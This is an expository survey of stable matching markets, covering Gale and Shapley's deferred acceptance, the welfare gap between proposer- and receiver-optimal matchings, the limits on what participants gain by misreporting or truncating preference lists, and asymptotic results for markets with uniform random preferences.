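# The welfare gap and the gain from misreporting in stable matching markets with uniform and correlated preferences

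## Stable matchings and their two extremes, 1962 to 1976

In a two-sided matching market, the members of two groups seek partners in the other group and care which partner they get. Examples are medical graduates and hospitals, or pupils and schools. A matching is *stable* when no two participants would both prefer each other to their current partners. Many markets have several stable matchings, and a participant can do much better in one than in another. The *welfare gap* is the difference between one side's best and worst stable matchings, usually measured in places on the participants' preference lists. It also caps what a participant can gain by misreporting preferences to deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for finding a stable matching.

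The theory began with Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). The paper starts with a college that has a fixed number of places and cannot tell which of the applicants it admits will come. Applicants, in turn, may worry that a college will reject them if it learns that it is only their third choice. Gale and Shapley reduced the problem to a community of n men and n women who each rank everyone of the other sex, without ties. Most later papers kept the men and women. The neutral terms are *proposers*, for the side that makes the offers in deferred acceptance, and *receivers*, for the side that answers them. A partner's *rank* is that partner's position on a participant's list, where 1 is best.

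One of the examples in the 1962 paper has three people on each side:

| Proposer | List, best first | Receiver | List, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1, w2, w3 | w1 | m2, m3, m1 |
| m2 | w2, w3, w1 | w2 | m3, m1, m2 |
| m3 | w3, w1, w2 | w3 | m1, m2, m3 |

A *blocking pair* is a proposer and a receiver who are not partners but who prefer each other to the partners they have. A stable matching has no blocking pair. Three proposers and three receivers can pair off in six ways, and in this market three of the six are stable:

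| Stable matching | Sum of proposers' ranks | Sum of receivers' ranks |
|---|---|---|
| m1–w1, m2–w2, m3–w3 | 3 | 9 |
| m1–w2, m2–w3, m3–w1 | 6 | 6 |
| m1–w3, m2–w1, m3–w2 | 9 | 3 |

In the top row every receiver has her last choice, but the matching is stable because every proposer has his first choice and none will leave. The matching m1–w1, m2–w3, m3–w2 is unstable because m3 and w1 both have their last choices and rank each other second, so they would leave their partners for each other. The two remaining matchings are unstable for the same reason.

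### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley proved that every market of this kind has a stable matching by giving a procedure that finds one. In the first round, each proposer makes an offer to the receiver at the top of his list. Each receiver who has offers holds the best one and rejects the rest. In each later round, every proposer who was just rejected makes an offer to the next receiver on his list, and each receiver keeps only the best of her new offers and the one she was holding. She may drop a proposer she has held for several rounds. The procedure stops when every receiver has an offer. It is called *deferred acceptance* because the held offers become final only then.

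In the example, the procedure stops after one round because each proposer makes an offer to a different receiver. To see the rest of the mechanism, suppose instead that m3 prefers w1 to w3, so that his list is w1, w3, w2. Now m1 and m3 both make offers to w1, who holds m3 and rejects m1. Next m1 makes an offer to w2, who is holding m2 but prefers m1, so she rejects m2. Then m2 makes an offer to w3, who has no other offer, and the procedure ends with m1–w2, m2–w3 and m3–w1. The proposers have made five offers, and the ranks of their partners on their lists (2, 2 and 1) also add up to five. The two totals are always equal when everyone finds a partner, because a proposer matched with the k-th name on his list has made k offers.

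The outcome is stable because proposers only move down their lists and receivers only switch to proposers they prefer. If m prefers w to his final partner, he has already made her an offer and she has rejected him for someone she likes better. Her final partner is at least as good as that person, so she does not prefer m. The procedure also ends, since no proposer approaches the same receiver twice. Gale and Shapley put the limit at n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is five when each side has three members.

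The guarantee depends on the market having two sides. Gale and Shapley also described four boys who must pair up as roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first. All three rank the fourth boy last. No pairing is stable, because whoever rooms with the fourth boy would prefer either of the other two, and one of those two ranks him first.

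### Best for one side, worst for the other

A *stable partner* is someone a participant is matched with in at least one stable matching. In the example, everyone has three. Gale and Shapley's second theorem is that deferred acceptance gives every proposer his best stable partner, so its outcome is called the *proposer-optimal matching*.

The proof is by contradiction. If any proposer is rejected by a stable partner, there is a first such rejection, in which a receiver w rejects m because she has a better offer from m′. No stable partner has yet rejected m′, so he likes w at least as much as any of his stable partners. Because w is a stable partner of m, some stable matching pairs them. In that matching m′ has a different partner, whom he likes less than w, and w prefers m′ to m. So m′ and w block the matching, which contradicts its stability. Hence no proposer is ever rejected by a stable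 partner.

When the proposers make the offers, each receiver gets her worst stable partner. Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani give a short proof in *Two-Sided Markets*. Let m and w be partners in the proposer-optimal matching, and suppose that another stable matching gives w a partner she likes less than m. In that matching, m has a partner he likes less than w, because w is his best stable partner. Then m and w block the matching, which contradicts its stability. If the receivers make the offers instead, the result is the *receiver-optimal matching*, and the proposers get their worst stable partners. A market has exactly one stable matching when the two matchings are the same.

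Roth (1985), in *Conflict and Coincidence of Interest in Job Matching*, credits the result that one side's best stable matching is the other side's worst to lectures that Donald Knuth published in 1976, which later appeared in English as *Stable Marriage and Its Relation to Other Combinatorial Problems* (1997). Roth points out that this is odd, because firms normally compete with one another for good workers, while a firm and a worker share an interest in finding each other. Yet all the firms agree on which stable matching is best, and all the workers think it the worst. Even if every man ranks the same woman first, so that the men disagree about which of all possible matchings is best, they agree on the best stable one.

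Stability does not determine which side should make the offers, so someone has to choose. For college admissions, Gale and Shapley had the applicants propose, "on the philosophy that the colleges exist for the students".

The stable matchings between the two extremes have an order, which Knuth described in the same lectures and attributed to the mathematician John Conway. If each proposer picks the partner he prefers from any two stable matchings, no two proposers pick the same receiver. Suppose m picked w from the first matching and m′ picked her from the second. She would prefer one of them, say m, and then m and w would block the second matching. The picks therefore form a new matching, which is also stable and gives every receiver the less preferred of her two partners. If the proposers instead take their less preferred partners, the result is another stable matching, in which every receiver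 gets the partner she prefers. Mathematicians call an ordered set with this structure a *lattice*, which means that any two members have a least member above them both and a greatest member below them both. The proposer-optimal matching is at the top of the proposers' order and the receiver-optimal matching is at the bottom.

The three matchings of the example form a chain, in which the proposers prefer each row of the table to the next. Suppose instead that there are two copies of the market, and that everyone ranks the members of their own copy as before and puts all the members of the other copy below them. Each copy can be in any of its three stable matchings, so the combined market has nine. These nine do not form a chain, because the proposers disagree about some pairs. For example, one matching is best for the proposers in the first copy and worst for those in the second, while another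 is the reverse. If each proposer takes the partner they prefer from these two matchings, the result is the matching that is best for the proposers in both copies.

When the two sides differ in size or some participants refuse certain partners, someone may stay single. (Everyone is assumed to prefer any acceptable partner to being single, so two people who are single or badly matched can still block.) McVitie and Wilson (1970), in *Stable marriage assignment for unequal sets*, proved that a person who is single in one stable matching is single in all of them. A proposer with a partner in any stable matching also has one in the proposer-optimal matching, since he does at least as well there. A receiver with a partner in the proposer-optimal matching has one in every other stable matching, since the proposer-optimal matching is the worst of them for her. Every matching pairs equal numbers of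 proposers and receivers, so the same people must have partners in every stable matching. If a fourth proposer joins the example and every receiver ranks him last, he stays single in all three stable matchings. Comparing the two extremes for someone who has a partner therefore always means comparing partners.

### The welfare gap and its units

A person's welfare gap is the difference in rank between their worst and best stable partners, a quantity that Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2019) study in *Two-sided matching markets with correlated random preferences*. A side's welfare gap is the difference in its average partner rank between its worst and best stable matchings. Brilliantova and Hosseini (2022) use the term in this sense in *Fair Stable Matching Meets Correlated Preferences*. In the example, every participant's best stable partner has rank 1 and their worst has rank 3, so the gap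 is 2 ranks for each person, 2 on average for each side, and 6 in total for the three people on a side.

Two runs of deferred acceptance, one with each side making the offers, are enough to compute the gap. The two sides can have different gaps. In the changed market, where a single swap on m3's list puts w1 above w3, the receivers' total gap falls by half to 3 ranks, while the proposers' total falls to 4.

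*Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* (Wang, 2026) instead measures the distance by dividing a side's average rank in its worst stable matching by its average rank in its best. This ratio is 3 in the example. The *percentile gap* divides the welfare gap by the number of possible partners. It is two thirds here, the largest value possible in a market of three.

These measures can change differently as a market grows. With 100 copies of the example side by side, as above, there are 300 people on each side and 3 to the power of 100 stable matchings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Everyone still has three stable partners, at ranks 1, 2 and 3, so the gap is still 2 ranks and the ratio is still 3, but the percentile gap has dropped from 67 per cent to 0.67 per cent. A market can therefore have a huge number of stable matchings, and everyone in it can have more than one stable partner, while the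 difference for each person is small.

When average ranks are large, the ratio can be close to 1 even if the gap is many places. A move from rank 1 to rank 21 and a move from rank 500 to rank 520 both cover 20 places, but the ratio is 21 for the first and 1.04 for the second. The gap in a market may therefore vanish when measured as a ratio but grow when measured as a difference in ranks, so two theorems that seem to conflict may both be right. The choice of measure will matter for nearly every result on random preferences.

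A *utility difference* measures how much more a participant values their best stable partner than their worst. Ranks are only a stand-in for these values. If a receiver values her three possible partners at 10, 9.9 and 9.8, she loses 0.2 when she moves from her best stable partner to her worst. If she values them at 10, 5 and 0, she loses 10. Her list is the same in both cases, so counting ranks cannot distinguish them. The stable matchings are also the same because, as *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) notes, stability depends only on the rankings.

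The welfare gap is a property of the whole market, while the *sex-equality cost* is the difference between the two sides' rank sums within a single matching. In the example, the cost is 6 in both the proposer-optimal and receiver-optimal matchings and 0 in the middle one. The welfare gap can be zero even when the sex-equality cost is not. Suppose the proposers' lists stay the same but all three receivers rank m1 first, m2 second and m3 third. Then m1 and w1 are each other's first choice and must be partners, after which m2 gets w2 and m3 gets w3. With only one stable matching, the welfare gap is zero, but the proposers' ranks add up to 3 and the receivers' to 6, so the sex-equality cost is 3. The sex-equality cost is also harder to work with, because finding the stable matching that minimizes it is strongly NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

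Papers use "gap" in several senses, which can cause confusion. Brilliantova and Hosseini themselves use "welfare gap" at one point for the difference between the two sides. The "utility gap" in *Stable Matchings with Minimum Utility Gap* (2026) compares the utilities of different people within one stable matching, as a test of fairness. Wang's "quantile gap" compares how highly the market in general regards each of two partners, and it can be zero for every couple even when the welfare gap is large.

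## What a false report can gain at most, 1981 to 1991

The organizers of a centralized market cannot check the preference lists that participants submit, so anyone who expects a better partner from a false list may submit one. In a one-to-one market that uses deferred acceptance, a proposer never gains from a false list, and a receiver acting alone can gain at most her own welfare gap.

### Why proposers should tell the truth

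A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, proved that submitting the true list is a dominant strategy for a proposer. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved this independently.

A proposer gains nothing by skipping a popular receiver to approach a more realistic one before his rivals do. Receivers commit to nobody until the procedure ends, so an early offer has no advantage over a late one. To prove this, Dubins and Freedman make the would-be liar, whom they call Machiavelli, wait until all the other proposers have found partners. The procedure will then end as soon as z, the one receiver without an offer, gets one. Machiavelli starts making offers, each of which may set off a chain of rejections. The main lemma is that if he approaches extra receivers, every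 offer and rejection that would have happened otherwise still happens eventually. The extra offers only give receivers more to choose from, so they still reject everyone they would have rejected without them.

Suppose that honesty gets Machiavelli his fifth choice and that some false list gets him u, his third choice. Removing everyone he likes less than u from the false list leaves only names from his top three. When he was honest, his top four choices all rejected him before z had any offer. By the lemma, approaching only some of those four cannot bring z an offer either, so everyone on the shortened list rejects him, including u. By the lemma again, u also rejects him when he uses the whole false list, which contradicts the assumption that this list gets him u.

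### No stable procedure protects everyone

Roth also proved in his 1982 paper that no procedure that always produces a stable matching makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for every participant. His proof uses a market with three people on each side, and the following market of that size shows why the result holds.

| Proposer | List, best first | Receiver | List, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
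| m1 | w1, w2, w3 | w1 | m2, m1, m3 |
| m2 | w2, w1, w3 | w2 | m1, m2, m3 |
| m3 | w1, w3, w2 | w3 | m1, m3, m2 |

This market has two stable matchings, and m3 and w3 are partners in both. The proposer-optimal matching also pairs m1 with w1 and m2 with w2, while the receiver-optimal one pairs m1 with w2 and m2 with w1. A stable procedure must produce one of them.

Someone can gain by lying whichever matching the procedure chooses. If it chooses the proposer-optimal matching, w1 can swap the last two names on her list and report m2, m3, m1. On the submitted lists, m3 and w1 now block that matching. Only the receiver-optimal matching is still stable, so the procedure has to give w1 her first choice. If the procedure chooses the receiver-optimal matching instead, m1 can report w1, w3, w2. He and w3 then block that matching, and the procedure has to give him w1.

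Truthful reporting can be a dominant strategy for everyone if the organizers give up stability. For instance, the proposers could take turns in a fixed order, each choosing from the remaining receivers without regard to the receivers' lists.

### The most that one person can gain

In *A Further Note on the Stable Matching Problem*, Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1987) extended Dubins and Freedman's theorem to coalitions that may include people from both sides. If the members of a coalition submit false lists and nobody else changes theirs, no matching that is stable for the submitted lists gives every member a partner whom they truly prefer to their best stable partner.

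For a coalition of one, this means that nobody can get a better partner than their best true stable partner by misreporting, whichever stable procedure the market uses. Proposers in deferred acceptance already have that partner, so they gain nothing by misreporting. An honest receiver gets her worst true stable partner, so she can gain at most her personal welfare gap.

For deferred acceptance, the one-person limit has a short proof based on a *rejection run*, in which one receiver, w, refuses every offer while everyone else follows their true lists. The run ends when some proposer has been rejected by everyone on his list. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (1999), in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited*, used the run to find a receiver's best stable partner. Kupfer (2026), in *One Strategic Woman*, gives a compact version of the argument, which follows.

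*Every offer that can occur under any report by w also occurs in the rejection run.* Suppose this is false, and let m's offer to x be the first that does not occur in the rejection run. First offers are the same in both runs, so m has made an earlier offer, and some receiver y has just rejected him. All the offers up to that point also occur in the rejection run. If y is w, she rejects m in that run too. If y is someone else, she rejected m for a better offer, which she also gets in the rejection run, so she rejects him there as well. Either way, m goes on to x in the rejection run, which is a contradiction.

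*No report gets w anyone better than b, her favourite among those who approach her in the rejection run, and one report gets her b.* The first claim follows from the previous step. To get b, w can submit a *truncation*, a report that keeps her true order but declares everyone below a chosen point unacceptable. If she cuts her list just below b, she refuses everyone who approaches before him, just as in the rejection run. She accepts b when he arrives and keeps him to the end because nobody she prefers ever approaches her.

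*The resulting matching is stable for the true lists.* Everyone except w told the truth, so any blocking pair must consist of w and a man she prefers to b. He would also have to prefer her to his own partner, so he would have made her an offer on his way down his list. But no man she prefers to b made her an offer. Hence b is one of her stable partners, and no report can get her a better partner than the best of these.

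*Finally, b is her best stable partner.* If she had a better one, c, she could cut her list just below c. A stable matching that pairs her with c would remain stable for the submitted lists. By McVitie and Wilson's theorem, she would have a partner in every matching stable for those lists, so deferred acceptance would give her c or someone better, which the second step ruled out.

A receiver can therefore reach the limit by truncating just below her best stable partner. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor had described this strategy in 1985. In the three-by-three example from Gale and Shapley's paper, the rejection run brings w1 offers from m1, m3 and m2, in that order. She can have any of the three:

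| List that w1 submits | Partner of w1 | Resulting matching | Offers made |
|---|---|---|---|
| m2, m3, m1 (true) | m1 | m1–w1, m2–w2, m3–w3 | 3 |
| m2, m3 | m3 | m1–w2, m2–w3, m3–w1 | 6 |
| m2 | m2 | m1–w3, m2–w1, m3–w2 | 9 |

When w1 lists only m2, she refuses m1. He goes to w2, who drops m2 for him, and m2 goes to w3, who drops m3. Next m3 tries w1, who refuses him, and then w2, who drops m1 for him. Then m1 goes to w3, who drops m2, and m2 goes to w1. All three receivers now have their first choices, although only w1 lied. If w1 lists both m2 and m3, the chain stops when m3 reaches her, and the result is the middle matching.

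With full information, the receivers who can gain by truncation are exactly those with at least two stable partners, and the most each can gain is her personal gap. The theorem depends only on the receiver's preference order over partners, so it holds whether one measures the gain in ranks or in utility.

Gale and Sotomayor showed that if every receiver truncates her list just below her best stable partner, deferred acceptance produces the receiver-optimal matching. Shen, Tang and Deng, in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, proved that any group of receivers can do this at the same time and that each of them gets her best stable partner. No subgroup can then make all its members better off by changing its lists again. Which side makes the offers may therefore matter little if the other side is fully informed and acts on that information.

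### What a receiver needs to know

The gap is an upper bound on the gain and does not predict what people will gain. To reach it, a receiver has to know where to cut her list. Teo and colleagues point out that she could learn this without knowing anyone else's preferences, by refusing every offer and seeing who proposes. But in a centralized market she submits one list and sees only the result. To work out in advance who would propose, she would need to know the lists that everyone else submits.

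If she cuts too much from her list, she may end up single. In the market used above for the impossibility theorem, w3 ranks m1 first, but her only stable partner is m3. Suppose she lists only m1. He proposes to w1, displaces m3 and stays there. Then m3 proposes to w3, who refuses him, and to w2, who also refuses him because she already has m2. Both m3 and w3 end up single, although an honest report would have matched them. Starting in 1999, economists studied whether truncation is still worthwhile for someone who does not know the other lists.

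### Coalitions and colleges with several places

Under the coalition theorem, the members of a coalition cannot all exceed the limit, but some of them can. Dubins and Freedman at first suspected that if one lying proposer did better, another would have to do worse. Gale sent them a counterexample with three proposers, each of whom gets his second choice when all report honestly. If one of them approaches his second choice first, he still gets her, and the other two get their first choices, because he never makes the offer that would have set off a chain of rejections against them.

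The liar in this example gains nothing himself, so he has no selfish reason to help. Huang showed in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* that every scheme in which proposers lie to help one of their group, without any liar losing, includes at least one liar whom no such scheme can ever help. Taking turns or drawing lots therefore cannot give every liar a chance of gaining unless some also risk a loss.

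Receivers can exceed the limit in a similar way. Gonczarowski and Friedgut (2013), in *Sisterhood in the Gale-Shapley Matching Algorithm*, describe a market of four people on each side in which one receiver has her second choice in every stable matching. If she and another receiver both reorder their lists, she gets her first choice. The other receiver gets her second choice, which is better than she would get if both were honest, but her best stable partner is her first choice. The theorem still holds because only one of the two exceeds her limit.

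An institution with several places can do the same thing alone. Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, corrected a view that he had himself once expressed, that one can treat a college with several places as if it were several separate colleges with one place each. His example has three colleges and four students:

| College | Places | List, best first | Student | List, best first |
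|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | s1 | c3, c1, c2 |
| c2 | 1 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | s2 | c2, c1, c3 |
| c3 | 1 | s3, s1, s2, s4 | s3 | c1, c3, c2 |
| | | | s4 | c1, c2, c3 |

Every student can have their first choice, which puts s3 and s4 in c1, s2 in c2 and s1 in c3. This is the only stable matching, so the welfare gap is zero. Now suppose that c1 declares only s2 and s4 acceptable. When the students make the offers, c1 refuses s3, who goes to c3 and displaces s1. c1 also refuses s1, who then goes to c2 and displaces s2, and s2 applies to c1. As a result, c1 gets its second and fourth choices instead of its third and fourth. It prefers this if it always prefers to replace a student with one it ranks higher. The new matching is also the only stable one for the submitted lists, so the lie works under every stable procedure.

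If we treat the two places at c1 as two receivers with the same list, they form a coalition in which one member gains more than the limit and the other loses nothing. If they were separate people, one would have to do the other a favour, but a college benefits when either of its places improves. Roth concluded that no stable procedure makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for colleges. It remains one for students when they make the offers, since each fills only one place. The welfare gap therefore reliably caps the gain from misreporting for individuals, but not for hospitals or schools with several places.

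### When everyone must submit a full list

In some markets, participants can reorder their lists but cannot truncate them. Teo and colleagues studied one such market, the assignment of pupils to secondary schools in Singapore. A pupil could name six schools, and the ministry filled in the rest of the list by distance from home. Pupils could not declare a school unacceptable, and a school with free places could not refuse a pupil.

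A receiver who must submit a full list can still gain by reordering it, as w1 did in the impossibility example when she reached her first choice by swapping two names. But with full lists, each receiver holds someone from her first offer onwards, so the procedure stops once every receiver has had an offer. A receiver who truncates her list can stay free and keep the chain of proposals going. In Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example, each proposer starts with a different receiver, so with compulsory full lists the procedure ends after one round whatever the receivers report. No receiver can gain there, even if all three collude, although the welfare gap is as large as a market of three allows.

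Teo and colleagues found a way to compute the best reordering for one receiver who knows all the other lists. She first runs deferred acceptance with her true list and notes everyone who makes her an offer. She can get any of these proposers by moving him to the top of her list. Each change may bring offers from new proposers, and she moves each of them to the top in turn until nobody new appears. She then picks the best proposer she has found. With n proposers, she needs at most n runs.

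Reordering can gain a receiver much less than truncating, as their example with five people on each side shows. The first receiver gets her fourth choice if she is honest. She could get her first choice, who is her best stable partner, by truncating, but only her third by reordering. Three of the other receivers could also get their first choices by truncating but gain nothing by reordering, and the last already has her first choice.

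The authors then simulated random markets in which every order of preference was equally likely, and counted the receivers who could gain by reordering:

| People on each side | Markets simulated | Average share of receivers who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 100 | about 6% |

In 74 per cent of the smallest markets, no receiver could gain. In one market of eight, six receivers could have gained by truncating but none by reordering. Teo and colleagues took the results as a sign that the number of gainers grows more slowly than the market, but three market sizes are weak evidence, especially since the share rises before it falls. The simulations also count only how many receivers could gain, not how much, so the few who could might still have gained many places.

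### Making oneself less attractive

A receiver who cannot shorten her own list may be able to get the same result by changing how others rank her. Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, studies participants who deliberately make a bad impression on partners they do not want, for example in an interview. In *cutoff tanking*, a participant chooses one of her stable partners and gets everyone she ranks below him to rank her last. Bailey proved that this leaves exactly the same stable matchings as truncating her list just below him. These are the original stable matchings in which she gets that partner or someone better.

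In Gale and Shapley's example, w1 can make herself unattractive to both m1 and m3, so that each ranks her last. m2 then ends up proposing to her, and all three receivers get their first choices, as they did when she listed only m2. If she makes herself unattractive only to m1, the result is the middle matching. In both cases she reports her full, true preferences, so a rule that requires full lists would not stop her.

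The same limit also applies to a participant who tanks alone, in any pattern. She cannot get a better partner than her best stable partner under the preferences that others held before she tanked. Proposers in deferred acceptance therefore gain nothing from tanking. Cutoff tanking only removes stable matchings, but other patterns can produce a matching that is unstable under the original preferences. Many more outcomes are possible if several receivers tank. When all receivers rank the proposers in the same order, there is only one stable matching before anyone tanks, but tanking by the receivers can support every complete pairing as an equilibrium.

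A participant who tanks still needs to know which partner to aim for, and she must be able to control how others see her. Bailey cites a 2024 survey in which applicants for American hospital training posts often said the interview day affected how they ranked programmes. This suggests that hospitals could tank, but Bailey has no evidence that they do.

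## The wide gap under uniform preferences, 1972 to 1992

The examples so far have only a few people on each side, and they show how large the welfare gap can be, not how large it usually is. To find the usual size, mathematicians needed a model of typical preferences. The simplest model has n proposers and n receivers, all of whom find each other acceptable. It assumes *uniform preferences*, meaning that each person's list is equally likely to be any of the n! possible orders, independently of every other list. Any agreement about who is desirable therefore arises by chance. The two sides must also be equal in size, because a single extra person removes nearly all of the gap, as Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno showed in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (2013).

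### How many offers the proposers make

The first result came from a study of computing time, Wilson's (1972) *An analysis of the stable marriage assignment algorithm*. It showed that finding a stable matching takes on the order of n ln n comparisons, and compared the analysis with computer experiments. The proposers' ranks add up to the number of offers, so a limit on the computing work also limits the ranks.

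The argument uses McVitie and Wilson's version of deferred acceptance, in which the proposers enter one at a time. Each newcomer makes offers until a receiver tentatively accepts him. If he displaces another proposer, that proposer continues down his own list. The next newcomer enters once another receiver has had her first offer. This version produces the same offers and final matching as Gale and Shapley's.

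Two changes make the offers easy to count. The first is to draw the preference lists during the procedure instead of beforehand, so a proposer who needs another name picks at random from the receivers he has not yet tried. Knuth called this the principle of deferred decisions in his 1976 lectures. The second is to let the proposers forget whom they have asked and pick at random from all n receivers every time. A receiver always rejects a repeated offer, so forgetting can add offers but cannot change the matching.

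Every offer now goes to a random receiver, and the procedure stops when each receiver has had at least one. This is the *coupon collector's problem* of finding how many random coupons a person must buy to own all n kinds. When k receivers have had no offer, the next offer reaches one of them with probability k/n, so the expected wait is n/k offers. These waits add up to n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is close to n(ln n + 0.58). For 1,000 people on each side, the total is about 7,485 offers. The last receiver accounts for 1,000 of them, and the last ten for 2,929. The proposers' expected average rank is therefore at most about 7.5.

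Real proposers never make an offer to the same receiver twice, so the true number of offers is slightly lower. The difference is small because each proposer approaches only a small share of the receivers and would seldom pick the same one twice even if repeats were allowed. Knuth proved a lower bound that is below Wilson's total by at most a multiple of (ln n)⁴, as Pittel recounts in *On likely solutions of the stable matching problem* (2017). The proposers' average rank is therefore close to ln n in a large market.

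Wilson's bound holds for any receivers' lists. Knoblauch (2007), in *Marriage Matching*, proved that the expected number of offers also approaches n ln n for any receivers' lists, as long as the proposers' lists are random. If all the receivers rank the proposers in the same order, Knuth's exact formula gives the proposers an average rank of about 6.5 in a market of 1,000. But that market has only one stable matching, so 6.5 is the proposers' worst result as well as their best. A low rank for the proposers therefore doesn't show that there is a gap. The gap depends on what the receivers get, which depends on their preferences.

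### What the receivers get

A receiver keeps the best of her offers. If v people make her offers, her partner's expected rank on her list is (n + 1)/(v + 1). Those v people occupy random positions on the list and divide the other n − v names into v + 1 stretches of equal expected length. The first stretch contains everyone she ranks above her partner, so its expected length is (n − v)/(v + 1), and adding one gives her partner's expected rank.

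In a market of 1,000, a receiver with seven offers can expect a partner ranked about 125, one with three offers about 250, and one with fifteen about 63. Receivers lose more places from a shortage of offers than they gain from a surplus, so their average is worse than 125. In a large market it is close to n/ln n, which is 145 for n = 1,000. Ashlagi and colleagues credit the full theorem to a 1989 paper by Pittel: as the market grows, the proposers' average rank divided by ln n and the receivers' average rank divided by n/ln n both tend to 1.

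If the receivers make the offers instead, the two figures change places. The receivers now have an average rank of about 7, and the proposers about 145. Each side's welfare gap is the difference between the two figures, about n/ln n − ln n:

| People on each side | Average rank in best stable matching | Average rank in worst stable matching | Welfare gap in ranks | Percentile gap | Ratio of worst to best |
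|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 145 | 138 | 13.8% | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 72,400 | 72,400 | 7.2% | 5,200 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 | 48.3 million | 48.3 million | 4.8% | 2.3 million |

The entries come from the large-market formulas and are only approximate for the smallest market. Using Wilson's total of 7,485 offers instead of n ln n would give figures of about 7.5 and 134 for 1,000 people.

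As the market grows, the gap in ranks and the ratio, which is about n/(ln n)², both grow without limit, but the percentile gap, roughly 1/ln n, shrinks towards zero. Halving the percentile gap requires squaring the size of the market, and it would fall to 1 per cent only with about 3 × 10⁴³ people on each side. Uniform preferences therefore imply a wide gap in percentiles too, for any market that could exist.

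Individual outcomes vary widely around the averages. In the proposer-optimal matching, the receivers' partner ranks roughly follow an exponential distribution. With 1,000 people on each side, about half the receivers have a partner ranked better than 100, while about one in twenty has a partner ranked worse than 430. Pittel (1992) proved in *On Likely Solutions of a Stable Marriage Problem* that with high probability the unluckiest receiver in a large market has a partner close to the bottom of her list. The unluckiest proposer's partner has a rank of order only (ln n)².

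### The trade-off between the two sides

The same 1992 paper also covers the stable matchings between the extremes. With high probability, the product of the proposers' total rank and the receivers' total rank is close to n³ in every stable matching, a result Pittel called the "law of hyperbola". Dividing each total by n shows that the product of the two sides' average ranks is about n.

A rough argument explains the rule. In a stable matching, a proposer whose partner has rank r prefers r − 1 receivers to that partner. With random lists, any given receiver w is one of them with probability about r/n. If the average of r over the n proposers is R, then about R of them prefer w to their own partners. Stability requires w to prefer her own partner to all of these proposers. He is therefore the best of about R proposers at random places on her list, so his rank is near n/R.

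In a market with n = 1,000, moving from the proposer-optimal matching to one where the proposers' average rank is 14 worsens their average by 7 places but improves the receivers' average from 145 to about 72. Each further place the proposers lose improves the receivers' average by less. The two averages are equal near √n, which is about 32, and with high probability a stable matching exists close to this point. Its ranks add up to about 63,000, compared with about 152,000 in either extreme matching, and its worst partner rank is only of order √n ln n.

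Pittel later compared the rule to the thermodynamic laws for gases, though physicists usually find such laws by observation, while this one follows from the definition of stability. He also reports that the stable matchings lie close to every point on a long stretch of the curve, so there is a nearly continuous range of compromises between the two extremes. An organizer who thinks it unfair to favour one side so heavily has many stable alternatives, although neither run of deferred acceptance finds them.

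### How many stable matchings there are

Knuth asked in his lectures how many stable matchings a market with uniform preferences has on average, and found a formula that could provide the answer. Pittel (2024) gives a short proof of the formula in *On constrained matchings, stable under random preferences*. If each person gives every possible partner a random score between 0 and 1 and prefers lower scores, the resulting preferences are uniform. In any given complete matching, proposer i gives his partner the score xᵢ and receiver j gives hers the score yⱼ.

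If i and j are not partners, i prefers j to his partner with probability xᵢ, and j prefers i to hers with probability yⱼ, so they form a blocking pair with probability xᵢyⱼ. Different pairs involve different scores, so for fixed xs and ys, the matching is stable with probability equal to the product of 1 − xᵢyⱼ over all pairs who are not partners. Averaging this product over all values of the xs and ys gives the probability that one particular matching is stable. Multiplying by n!, the number of complete matchings, gives the expected number of stable ones.

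For two people on each side, the product has two factors with no variables in common, and each averages 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A given matching is therefore stable with probability 9/16, and the expected number of stable matchings is 2 × 9/16 = 9/8. Direct counting confirms this, since 14 of the 16 possible sets of preference lists have one stable matching and the other two have two, for an average of 18/16 = 9/8.

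The integral is much harder to evaluate for large n. In 1989 Pittel showed that the expected number of stable matchings is close to (n ln n)/e. That is about 2,500 matchings when each side has 1,000 people and about 5.1 million when each side has a million.

The average number of stable matchings can be far from the typical number. Some markets have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ stable matchings, and Knuth, Motwani and Pittel warned in *Stable Husbands* (1990) that such markets might be common enough to raise the average even if most markets had few. The 1992 paper partly addressed this concern by proving that a random market has, with high probability, at least √(n/ln n) stable matchings. For n = 1,000, this bound is only 12, far below the average of 2,500.

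Lennon and Pittel later calculated that the mean squared number of stable matchings is about 1.18 times the square of the mean. The standard deviation is therefore about 43 per cent of the mean, which is too small for a few extreme markets to account for most of the mean. So in large markets the number is of order n ln n with a probability of at least 0.84. According to *Stable Matchings with Correlated Preferences* by Hoffman, Levy and Mossel, it was unknown as of 2023 whether the number stays close to a fixed multiple of n ln n as markets grow.

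### How many stable partners a receiver has

A market can have many stable matchings that differ for only a few people, so a large number of stable matchings does not show that many people can gain. In *Stable Husbands*, Knuth and colleagues therefore counted the stable partners of a single receiver, w. They used a procedure close to the rejection run. It starts from the proposer-optimal matching, which gives w her worst stable partner. She rejects him, and he continues down his list, which may displace others. When w gets an offer from someone she prefers to everyone who has proposed to her before, she accepts, and the result is another stable matching. She then rejects this partner too, and the procedure continues until some proposer has been rejected by every receiver.

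After the first stable matching, w therefore gains a stable partner each time she gets an offer better than all her earlier ones. Her list is random, so each of her first k offers is equally likely to be the best of them, and the k-th offer beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/k. Among m offers, the expected number that do so is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or roughly ln m.

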